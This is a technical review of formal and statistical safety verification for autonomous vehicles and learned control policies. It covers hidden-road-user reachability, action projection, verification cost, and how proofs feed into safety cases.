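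Tan and colleagues then searched for the hidden vehicle that would leave the car with the worst options. In six scenes, they found one that would hit the car on its planned path but that another manoeuvre could avoid. In the other two, they found no collision within the search budget. The six collisions are avoidable in the sense that a suitable manoeuvre exists for each particular hidden trajectory, but a car that has not yet seen the other vehicle may not know which manoeuvre to choose.

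Memory also makes detection errors last longer. Suppose the detector misses a cyclist in plain view, and she then rides behind a bus. Without memory, the hidden set would include her as soon as she is behind the bus, but a car with memory has recorded her position as empty, so its set may leave her out until road users from other hidden areas could have reached the same place. Nyberg and colleagues assume perfect perception within the line of sight, and suggest relaxing this assumption by treating a narrow strip inside the visible area as hidden. This would help with errors near the area's edge but not with a cyclist missed in the middle.

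### Slowing early instead of braking late

In all three of Orzechowski and colleagues' scenarios, the fallback took over even when no other vehicle was present, because their simple planner drove normally until the check failed. Nyberg and colleagues avoid this by making the planner anticipate the check. Their program builds a tree of possible speed profiles and works out what the car would see at each point along them. It keeps a branch only if

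- the car avoids all visible road users, assuming they move as predicted;
- from the end of the branch, the car can still brake without touching any position that a visible or hidden road user could reach.

Among the remaining branches, it chooses the one that would be best if nobody appeared.

They tested this in a one-dimensional simulation of a car approaching the crest of a hill, where its view shrinks from 50 m to 15 m. The car's target speed is 15 m/s, and it can brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 s. It needs 25.5 m to stop from that speed, so if a stationary car came into view 15 m ahead, it would hit that car at about 10 m/s. It must slow to about 11.3 m/s to be able to stop within 15 m.

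A planner that ignored hidden traffic could not stop in time. With a safety filter, the same planner stopped just in time, but it made an emergency stop even when no car was there. If the road was clear, it then accelerated hard until the filter intervened again. The anticipating planner slowed down gently before the crest and never needed the filter. The guarantee therefore requires the car to slow down, but not to brake harshly. The test is very simple, though. The planner knows the shape of the crest, and its memory tracks only the positions of hidden vehicles, so it assumes they may have any speed up to 20 m/s.

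In *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Zheng, Yang and colleagues apply a similar idea to intersections. They derive speed limits from the reachable sets of vehicles that could be hidden from view, and jointly optimise a trajectory for exploring the intersection and a fallback trajectory.

### Attaching the check to a learned policy

When the check rejects a learned policy's proposed movement, the simplest response is to switch to the last verified fallback. Action projection usually intervenes less.

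To find the safe action closest to the proposed one, Kochdumper and colleagues compute the reachable set for all possible actions at once and record how each reachable state depends on the action. Suppose that a car is travelling at 8 m/s and can choose any constant acceleration $u$ between −6 and 2 m/s². Write it as $u = -2 + 4\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between −1 and 1. After one second the car has travelled

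$$8 + \tfrac12 u = 7 + 2\alpha \ \text{metres},$$

give or take, say, 0.2 m for disturbances. If the hidden set could by then begin 8 m ahead, the action is safe at that moment only if $7 + 2\alpha + 0.2 < 8$. This requires $\alpha < 0.4$, or $u < -0.4$ m/s². If the policy proposes accelerating at 1.5 m/s², projection therefore makes the car brake very gently. If the car's position estimate may also be wrong by 0.3 m, the limit becomes −1 m/s².

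When the actions include steering as well as acceleration, the reachable positions depend on products of the two. An ordinary zonotope can represent only linear dependence, so Kochdumper and colleagues use polynomial zonotopes, which can also represent products and powers. Each overlap between a reachable set and an obstacle gives a constraint on the actions, and an optimisation program finds the action closest to the policy's output that satisfies all the constraints.

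In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, a policy trained by reinforcement learning collided ten times without this correction and never with it. The car reached its goal in 96.25% of runs with the correction, compared with 95.35% without it. The optimisation took 0.043 seconds on average. In a separate test with a simulated quadrotor, training with the correction produced smoother flight than adding it after training. A policy trained only with a penalty for entering the forbidden region still entered it.

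These results assume that the car has detected every road user. The driving policy receives the states of the surrounding vehicles, and a separate program predicts everything those vehicles could do within the traffic rules. The allowance for bounded measurement errors does not cover a vehicle that the car hasn't detected. Kochdumper and colleagues also tested the method on a small physical racing car, where the obstacles were the points measured by its laser scanner, so the analysis left out anything behind those points.

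An engineer could add the hidden set as another moving obstacle, since the method already handles obstacles that change over time. But the check in the traffic scenarios covers only the next 0.8 seconds. In that time, the hidden car from the earlier example travels 11 m and is still 19 m from the crossing, so the check would let the automated car drive on until it could no longer stop in time. Kochdumper and colleagues mention that the guarantee could be extended beyond this horizon by adding a separate fail-safe planner or by requiring every plan to end with the car at rest in a safe state.

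### When a safe car never gets past

Worst-case sets are most restrictive when a pedestrian may be standing at the edge of the hidden area. Suppose a car is passing so close to a parked van that someone at the van's front corner could step in front of the car before it responds. The car must then always be able to stop before that corner. With the response time and braking used above, it may travel at most 2.7 m/s when it is 2 m away and 0.9 m/s when it is half a metre away. If the corner stays hidden until the car reaches it, the permitted speed falls to zero and the car never passes.

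Moving sideways can reveal the pedestrian sooner. Suppose she is standing 1 m in front of the van and half a metre in from its side, and the camera is at the car's front bumper. If the camera passes 1 m from the van's side, she comes into view when the car is 3 m from her along the road. With 2 m of clearance, she comes into view at 5 m, and the highest speed from which the car can stop before reaching her rises from 3.7 to 5.3 m/s.

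In *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured the drawbacks of caution and proposed a risk-based alternative. They assume that a vehicle in a hidden stretch of lane is equally likely to have any position and any constant speed up to a maximum. The risk at a point ahead grows with the share of these position and speed combinations that would reach it within a given time. For example, with a hidden stretch of 20 m, a top speed of 14 m/s and a time of two seconds, about 29% of the combinations reach a point 10 m beyond the end of the stretch, but only 0.8% reach a point 25 m beyond it. A worst-case set contains both points, while the risk-based method treats the further one as much less dangerous.

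The method then converts the total risk into a speed limit, which never falls below a chosen minimum. This minimum keeps the car from stopping forever, but it also removes the guarantee, because it applies even where the car could not stop in time for a hidden road user.

Park and colleagues compared three planners in five simulated scenarios, with 500 runs of each. A hidden road user was on a conflicting route in every scenario, so the collision rates are far higher than they would be in ordinary traffic. The set-based planner used a method by Koschi and Althoff. The table gives the collision rate and the average time to get through:

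| Scenario | Ignores hidden traffic | Risk-based | Set-based | Set-based runs that froze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8%, 14.2 s | 6.0%, 20.6 s | 0%, 31.5 s | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.6%, 15.0 s | 0.2%, 16.8 s | 0%, 27.3 s | 0.6% |
| 3 | 8.6%, 8.8 s | 1.4%, 13.0 s | 0%, 21.6 s | 0% |
| 4 | 1.2%, 11.1 s | 0.4%, 17.4 s | 0%, 27.6 s | 0% |
| 5 | 24.0%, 12.6 s | 10.0%, 13.8 s | 0%, 30.3 s | 97.8% |

According to the abstract, the risk-based method took 1.48 times as long as the planner that ignores hidden traffic and reduced collisions by a factor of up to 6.14. Both figures match scenario 3. In scenario 5, with hidden pedestrians, the method reduced collisions by a factor of only 2.4 and still hit someone in one run out of ten. Park and colleagues also state that their method increased the collision rate by 0.4% compared with the set-based planner. That figure matches scenario 4, but the increase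 was six percentage points in scenario 1 and ten in scenario 5.

The set-based planner had no collisions in 2,500 runs, but it avoided many of them by not moving. In scenario 5, it froze in 489 of 500 runs, and the other 11 are too few to show that it can pass hidden pedestrians safely. Its discomfort score, which counts acceleration and braking above 4 m/s², was no higher than the risk-based method's in any scenario, although standing still also lowers the score. Some of the freezing may be avoidable by reasoning over successive observations, which Park and colleagues name as future work. A different planner may also help, since Nyberg and colleagues' crest test shows how much the planner behind a safety check can matter.

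Another way to keep the car moving is to treat the hidden set as a cost, as van der Ploeg, Nyberg and colleagues (2023) do in *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark*. Their planner marks on a grid the positions that hidden road users could reach, spreads each mark into a smooth field of risk, and looks for a trajectory with little risk and good progress. They argue that hard constraints can stop a car completely where much of the road is hidden, and leave it without a plan when no trajectory satisfies them all. With a cost, the planner can still choose the least risky option. But a large enough reward for progress can outweigh the risk of hitting someone, as it can in the reward used to train a policy.

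### What learned policies do about hidden people

Some learned systems are trained to keep track of road users who have gone out of sight. *BeyondSight* (Papais, 2026) compares a network of the same name with an older one, SparseDrive. Both plan a car's path from sensor data. In one example, a vehicle disappears behind another, and SparseDrive stops tracking it and plans a path across the hidden vehicle's actual future route. BeyondSight keeps an estimate of the hidden vehicle and leaves more room. The evaluation includes 600 samples in which a hidden road user's future path comes within 12 m of the car's plan over four seconds.

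*Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) and *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) both use reinforcement learning for automatic emergency braking in the simulator CARLA. In both, a car approaches a stationary vehicle as a pedestrian crosses from behind it. In some runs the pedestrian is visible before she goes behind the vehicle. In others she is hidden until she crosses, so memory does not help, and the policy can only learn to slow down whenever something blocks its view of a crossing.

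Such a policy learns how much to slow down from the pedestrians it meets in training. In both studies, the running pedestrians in the heavier-traffic tests move at 6 km/h, a brisk walking pace. They cover 0.8 m during a half-second response time, whereas a child running at 4 m/s covers 2 m. A policy could avoid every simulated pedestrian and still approach the crossing too fast for that child. A set-based check has the same weakness if its designer sets the top speed at 6 km/h, but that assumption is explicit, so an engineer can inspect and change it without retraining the policy.

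Real traffic data contain few examples of these dangers. Kahn and colleagues analysed recordings of more than 3,500 vehicles at a busy Canadian intersection, simulating what would happen if drivers ignored the vehicles they could not see. The recorded situations led to only two simulated collisions. When they added vehicles that blocked drivers' views, their method reportedly generated such collisions 4,000% more efficiently. This gives developers more cases for training and testing, but the search covers only the positions and speeds it samples.

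## Scaling from simple simulators to traffic

The Hamilton–Jacobi analysis of the taxiing aircraft took two seconds because the aircraft's state has only three variables. A grid stores a number for every combination of values, so with 100 points per variable the number of cells is

$$100^3 = 10^6, \qquad 100^6 = 10^{12}, \qquad 100^{18} = 10^{36}$$

for three, six and 18 variables. At two seconds per million cells, six variables would take about 23 days. The 18 variables of Hu's driving study would take about $6 \times 10^{22}$ years. Faster hardware hardly helps, since a machine a thousand times as fast could handle only one more variable in the same time.

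### Where the cost comes from

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of road users. If each road user, including the car, has four variables (two for position, one for speed and one for heading), a scene with the car and two others has 12 variables, or $10^{24}$ cells. The set-based checks for hidden traffic avoid this growth by computing the area each road user could reach separately, so twenty road users take about twenty times as much computation as one. However, separate sets cannot represent reactions, such as a cyclist braking because the car has pulled out.

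Forward methods don't store a grid, so extra variables affect them less. A degree-three polynomial, such as those used in Taylor models, has at most 20 terms in three variables and 1,330 in 18. Growth becomes exponential again if the analyst has to split the range of every variable to get useful bounds.

Verification also takes longer as the horizon grows. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, timed 20 rounds of training in which a verifier analysed all the steps as one function. For a car following a lane, with three state variables, increasing the horizon from five steps to 20 raised the time from 9.6 to 185.5 seconds. For a quadrotor with 12 variables, an increase from five steps to eight raised it from 30.9 to 403.6 seconds. Adding the eighth step multiplied the time by 2.7, and at that rate 15 steps would take about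 five days.

Larger networks also take longer to verify. A fully connected layer of $n$ units that follows another of the same size has $n^2$ weights, and POLAR, the Taylor-model tool, also has to approximate the nonlinear units. Widening the hidden layers from 26 units, as in the robot navigation study, to 256 gives about ten times as many units and 97 times as many weights. POLAR's time per state would then rise from 2.5 seconds to between about 25 seconds and four minutes, depending on whether the units or the weights take up most of the time. Exact methods can slow down much more, because their worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of nonlinear units, as Marzari and colleagues note.

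Discretizing a 64-entry memory vector on a grid would give $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ combinations even if each entry took only two values. Extracting a small controller avoids enumerating these combinations but replaces the original policy, while sampling, as in RNN-ProVe, gives up the absolute guarantee.

A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 numbers, but if a model computes the image from three state variables, the reachable set still has only three dimensions. The size of the image only makes it slower to bound the policy's actions. In a finite POMDP, by contrast, every distinct image is another observation that the controller's tables must cover.

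### Finding every unsafe input

Even a single decision can be expensive to analyse completely. Marzari and colleagues report tests of tools that look for all the inputs for which a network chooses an unsafe action,

$$\Gamma = \{\, x \in \mathcal{X} : f(x) \in \mathcal{Y} \,\},$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ contains the permitted inputs and $\mathcal{Y}$ the unsafe outputs. Some of their results are:

| Task | Tool | Unsafe inputs covered | Error | Time |
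|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS, aircraft collision avoidance | Exact enumeration | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| LunarLander, a simulated landing | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin, formation flight | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

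On VCAS, PREMAP was about 500 times as fast as exact enumeration but missed 9.2% of the unsafe inputs. Since the missed inputs could be anywhere outside the region it found, its result can't certify any particular input as safe. The result is still useful for retraining because it shows where most of the failures are. The survey's authors also developed RF-ProVe, the fastest tool in the table.

These tests check one decision at a time, so they do not show how long it takes to verify a whole run.

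### Lengthening the verified horizon during training

If a verifier can prove a policy safe for only a few steps, one option is to train a different policy that it can prove safe for longer. Wu and colleagues do this with a curriculum that first requires provable safety over a short horizon, then lengthens the horizon in stages. Their program records starting regions that have violated the safety limits or come close, because a policy change that helps at step 20 can undo the proof for step 5.

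Two further techniques make long horizons feasible. The program computes bounds on the states at an intermediate step and restarts the analysis from there, which cut the time for 20 steps of lane following from 185.5 to 24.8 seconds. If the verifier can't prove one controller safe from every starting region, the program groups the remaining regions by the type of violation and trains a separate controller for each group. This raised the share of starting regions that the verifier could certify for the 12-variable quadrotor from 74.7% to 100%.

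| Task | State variables | Steps verified | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Car among five moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 |

Wu and colleagues also simulated 500 steps from each of ten million starting states and found no violations. This puts the share of unsafe starts below about three in ten million with 95% confidence, but that bound is statistical, and the proof covers only the verified horizon. In lane following, the longer proof came with a much lower average reward, 214 compared with 326 to 383 for the other methods. Rewards in the other tasks were closer to those of the other methods.

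These controllers take the exact state as input. Under partial observability, even choosing between them could be difficult, because the choice depends on the starting state. If the state estimate leaves two starting regions possible, the robot needs a controller that is safe from both. The proofs also assume that a neural network models the dynamics exactly, so they don't cover any difference between the network and the physical system.

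### Bounding the error of a learned model

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, which shares two authors with the work on curricula, drops the assumption that the dynamics are known. Its training also lengthens the horizon step by step, but the guarantee is statistical. The method works as follows:

1. Train a network to predict the next state, and apply it repeatedly to predict a run of $K$ steps from a known start.
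2. Compare such predictions with 1,000 recorded runs and choose an error margin for each step, so that a new run stays within all the margins with probability at least $1-\alpha$.
3. Draw $N$ new starting states. A start passes if no state within the margins around its predicted run is unsafe.

The method follows one predicted run at a time instead of a growing set, so it can handle many variables. The largest of its seven tasks has 72. If a share $\hat p$ of the starts pass, the main theorem gives

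$$\Pr(\text{safe for } K \text{ steps}) \ge \left(\hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta),$$

where $\delta$ allows for an unrepresentative sample of starts. The experiments use $N = 2{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Even if every start passes, the bound is $0.970 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.83$, so with these settings the method can't certify any policy as more than 83% safe.

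A smaller $\alpha$ raises this ceiling but requires more data. If the designer divides a total allowed error probability of 1% equally among 50 steps, each step gets 0.02%, which requires at least 4,999 recorded runs.

The theorem also requires the margins to hold with probability $1-\alpha$ from every starting state, whereas conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states. The errors could therefore be concentrated among the starts that pass, so the bound has to subtract $\alpha$ from the fraction of starts that pass instead of multiplying that fraction by $1-\alpha$. The difference is small if nearly all starts pass. If only half pass and $\alpha = 0.1$, the bound falls from 0.45 to 0.40, ignoring the sampling terms.

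In CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, the new method's policy kept a high guarantee for at least 50 steps, while none of the policies trained by other methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20. In the quadrotor tasks, some of the other policies matched the new method's guarantees, but only because their drones hardly moved. A verified horizon is therefore not very informative unless the policy's reward is reported with it.

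### Simpler policies

A decision tree compares one state variable at a time with a fixed threshold, so it divides the state space into boxes and assigns one action to each. *VESPA* (König, Marton et al., 2026) uses this structure to avoid the error of approximating a network. Its verifier cuts the set of current states exactly along the tree's thresholds and moves each piece forward under its own action. It then discards any piece that lies inside another with the same action.

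The weakness of this method is the number of pieces it can create. A tree of depth seven can have 128 leaves, so in the worst case one box splits into about two million pieces after three steps. Discarding redundant pieces helps, but on CartPole the verifier still ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs.

When verification fails, VESPA traces the failing pieces back to earlier states and starts half of the new training episodes there. On CartPole, where it traced back ten steps, this raised the average number of verified steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with at least 85.2 for the same procedure without these starting states. No policy passed verification for the full 200 steps, and the average return fell from 496 to 423. On MountainCar, a two-variable task in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the goal within 200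 steps from every permitted start, compared with 46 without the traced-back states.

König and colleagues also show that a high return is weak evidence that a policy is safe. They tried to verify six CartPole policies with nearly perfect returns over 200 steps, and none passed. One policy failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have had about a 0.01% chance of finding such a failure.

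The trees in these experiments receive the exact state. With a small measurement error, a state near a threshold could lead to either action, so the verifier would have to follow both and would run out of memory sooner. A tree that takes pixels as input would lose the advantage altogether, because a threshold on a pixel does not divide the state space along a straight line.

An analyst can also summarise the policy instead of replacing it. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) groups similar states from recorded runs into the nodes of a graph and labels each node in terms people can read. The model checker Storm then looks for paths to unsafe nodes. If it finds none, a second program searches for failures in simulation, starting from risky states and steering towards situations the recordings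 cover poorly.

Le and colleagues acknowledge that finding no violation in the graph does not prove the policy safe, since the recordings may lack the dangerous transitions. Finding a violation does not prove the policy unsafe either, although they treat it as certain proof. Suppose one recorded run goes from A to B and another from B to C, where B is a group of similar states. The graph then contains a path from A to C, even if the two runs passed through different states in B and no real run can get from A to C. Confirming the failure requires replaying the path in the simulator.

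### Combining local proofs into a failure rate

For many applications, the useful question is how often the policy will fail in normal use. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, estimate this for an underwater robot that steers itself into a docking cage. They divide the possible starts into regions $C_i$, estimate the probability $G(C_i)$ that a mission begins in each, and compute

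$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \approx \sum_i G(C_i)\,\bigl(1 - \Pr(\text{safe from } C_i)\bigr).$$

Suppose 70% of missions start in front of the cage, 25% start to one side and 5% start close to its frame. If the verifier proves the first two regions safe and reaches no conclusion about the third, the estimate is 5%. The true rate may be lower, because an unproved start may still be safe.

Each region also accounts for observation error by containing every true position that a noisy reading could represent. The local analysis uses a faster version of POLAR that approximates a ReLU unit with a polynomial only when the unit's input range includes zero. If the whole range is negative, the unit outputs zero, and if it is positive, the unit leaves its input unchanged, so neither case needs an approximation. This change reduced the average time from 128.5 to 6.7 seconds and tightened the bounds. With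 the original version, almost every starting region appeared unsafe.

Dong and colleagues tested 500 starts, using data from a real water tank. By Hoeffding's inequality, 500 independent samples give the share of unproved starts to within about nine percentage points with 99.9% confidence. They argue that the sample was large enough because the distribution of starting points, $G$, had stopped changing as they added more, but this does not bound the error in the failure rate. They studied crashes only in a virtual copy of the tank and ran the real robot only from starts that had passed. The local proofs require a complete model of the robot and its surroundings, which they name as a limitation.

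*From Global to Local* (2026) computes a coarse statistical certificate for the whole state space before use, then refines it around the current state while the system runs. Where it cannot certify any region, a conventional planner takes over from the learned policy. In a task that involves overtaking another agent and reaching a gate, this combination succeeded more often than the two alternatives tested over 500 starting conditions. The certificates hold only for the distributions from which the method draws its samples.

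### How the verified systems compare

In the table below, "exact" means the method computes the true answer for its model, while a "statistical" guarantee holds only with a stated probability or confidence. The figures for computational effort come from different computers and measure different things, so they indicate only the rough scale.

| System | Size | Horizon | Policy | What is uncertain | Guarantee | Cost | Real sensor data |
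|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junges and colleagues, grid worlds | up to 13,021 states | unlimited | any, behind a shield | which of several states | sound | 2 to 753 s | no |
| Carr and colleagues, grid world | 160,000 states | unlimited | nine-node controller | which of several states | exact | 2.3 hours | no |
| Marzari and Marchesini, 16×16 grid | 12 memory units | one decision | recurrent network | contents of the memory | statistical | 0.02 s, without training the classifier | no |
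| Lin and colleagues, taxiing aircraft | 3 variables | 20 s | formula using a network's estimates | estimation error | sound, apart from grid error | 2 s | no |
| Lin and colleagues, lunar rover | 3 variables | 5 s | network | growing estimation error | sound, apart from grid error | 30 minutes | no |
| Estornell and colleagues, two-link arm | 4 variables | several steps | six-layer network reading images | starting state | sound | 26 s to bound the images | no |
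| Navigation study, wheeled robot | laser and goal readings | one decision | hidden layers of 26 units | input error | sound for the actions only | 2.5 s per state | yes |
| Dong and colleagues, underwater robot | one docking robot | docking run | network | error in the starting position | sound for each start, statistical overall | 6.7 s on average | yes |
| Hu, car and person | 18 variables | 10 s | learned safety filter | the person's type and destination | statistical | 20,000 simulated runs | no |
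| Kochdumper and colleagues, traffic | one car among others | 0.8 s | network with corrected actions | future movements of others | sound | 0.043 s per decision | on a model car only |
| Wu and colleagues, lane following | 3 variables | 80 steps | network | exact start within a known region | sound | 25 s per 20 training rounds, at 20 steps | no |
| Wu and colleagues, quadrotor | 12 variables | 15 steps | several networks | exact start within a known region | sound | 50 s per 20 training rounds, at 8 steps | no |
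| *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* | up to 72 variables | at least 50 steps on CartPole | network | dynamics | statistical | 3,000 runs | no |
| König and colleagues, CartPole | 4 variables | at least 92.7 steps on average | decision tree | exact start within a known region | sound | limited by memory | no |
| König and colleagues, MountainCar | 2 variables | 200 steps | decision tree | exact start within a known region | sound | 16,384 starting regions | no |

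In the systems with 12 or more variables, either the policy receives the full state or the guarantee is only statistical. Only three rows involve real sensor data, and none includes a proof that a policy acting on real readings stays safe over a whole road journey.

### From the simulator to the road

A safety proof holds only for the sensors, dynamics and behaviour of others that the model describes, and a small change in any of these can invalidate it. In an earlier example, a car with 20 m of clear view could safely drive at 12.8 m/s on a dry road, where its brakes achieved 6 m/s². If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the same car travelling at the same speed hits an obstacle at the end of that distance at about 7.4 m/s.

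Allowing for braking as weak as 4 m/s² restores the guarantee and lowers the safe speed to 10.8 m/s. Each allowance makes the car drive more cautiously, and some errors are hard to allow for. For example, simulated camera images may never show low sun through a wet windscreen. In the robot navigation study, collisions became more frequent on the physical robot, although the pass rate hardly changed.

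A monitor can detect some of these errors during a journey. At each step, it compares the measured state with the range the model predicted a moment earlier. If the car slows less than the model allows, its speed soon falls outside the range, and the car can drive more slowly from then on. This works for brakes and tyres, whose effects the car can measure, but not for a pedestrian the detector has missed.

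Roads also vary more than simulators. A proof for one junction does not cover the next unless the model treats the positions of kerbs, lanes and parked cars as variables, which adds dimensions to the model. The set-based checks for hidden traffic avoid this by analysing the scene around the car while it drives, so each calculation must finish in a fraction of a second. Retraining the policy also requires a new proof, because a proof for one set of network weights does not carry over to another.

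### Where a proof could enter a safety case

Road deployments now rely mainly on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use, such as carrying passengers in one city. The developer divides this claim into smaller ones about the brakes, the sensors, the driving software and the response to faults. The evidence includes simulation, tests on closed tracks and driving data such as Waymo's comparison with human drivers. Monitoring continues after launch, and an incident like the collision in Santa Monica can show that part of the argument needs to change.

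A reachability proof could support one of the smaller claims, for example that the car can always stop before any ground that a hidden road user could reach. The proof's assumptions then become claims that need evidence of their own. If no collision of this kind can occur while all the assumptions hold, then

$$\Pr(\text{collision}) \le \sum_i \Pr(\text{assumption } i \text{ fails}).$$

Suppose that each time the car passes a parked van, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the brakes are weaker than assumed, a one-in-100,000 chance that a pedestrian is faster than assumed, and a one-in-10,000 chance that the detector misses a visible pedestrian. The bound is about one in 9,000, and the detector accounts for 90% of it. Halving the detector's failures would therefore nearly halve the bound, while better brakes would hardly improve it. All three probabilities would have to come from driving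 data and monitoring, because the proof doesn't provide them.

Reachability analysis can also help with testing. Engineers can take starting states from a backward reachable tube and recreate them in a detailed simulator or on a test track, instead of waiting for them to occur in random test drives.
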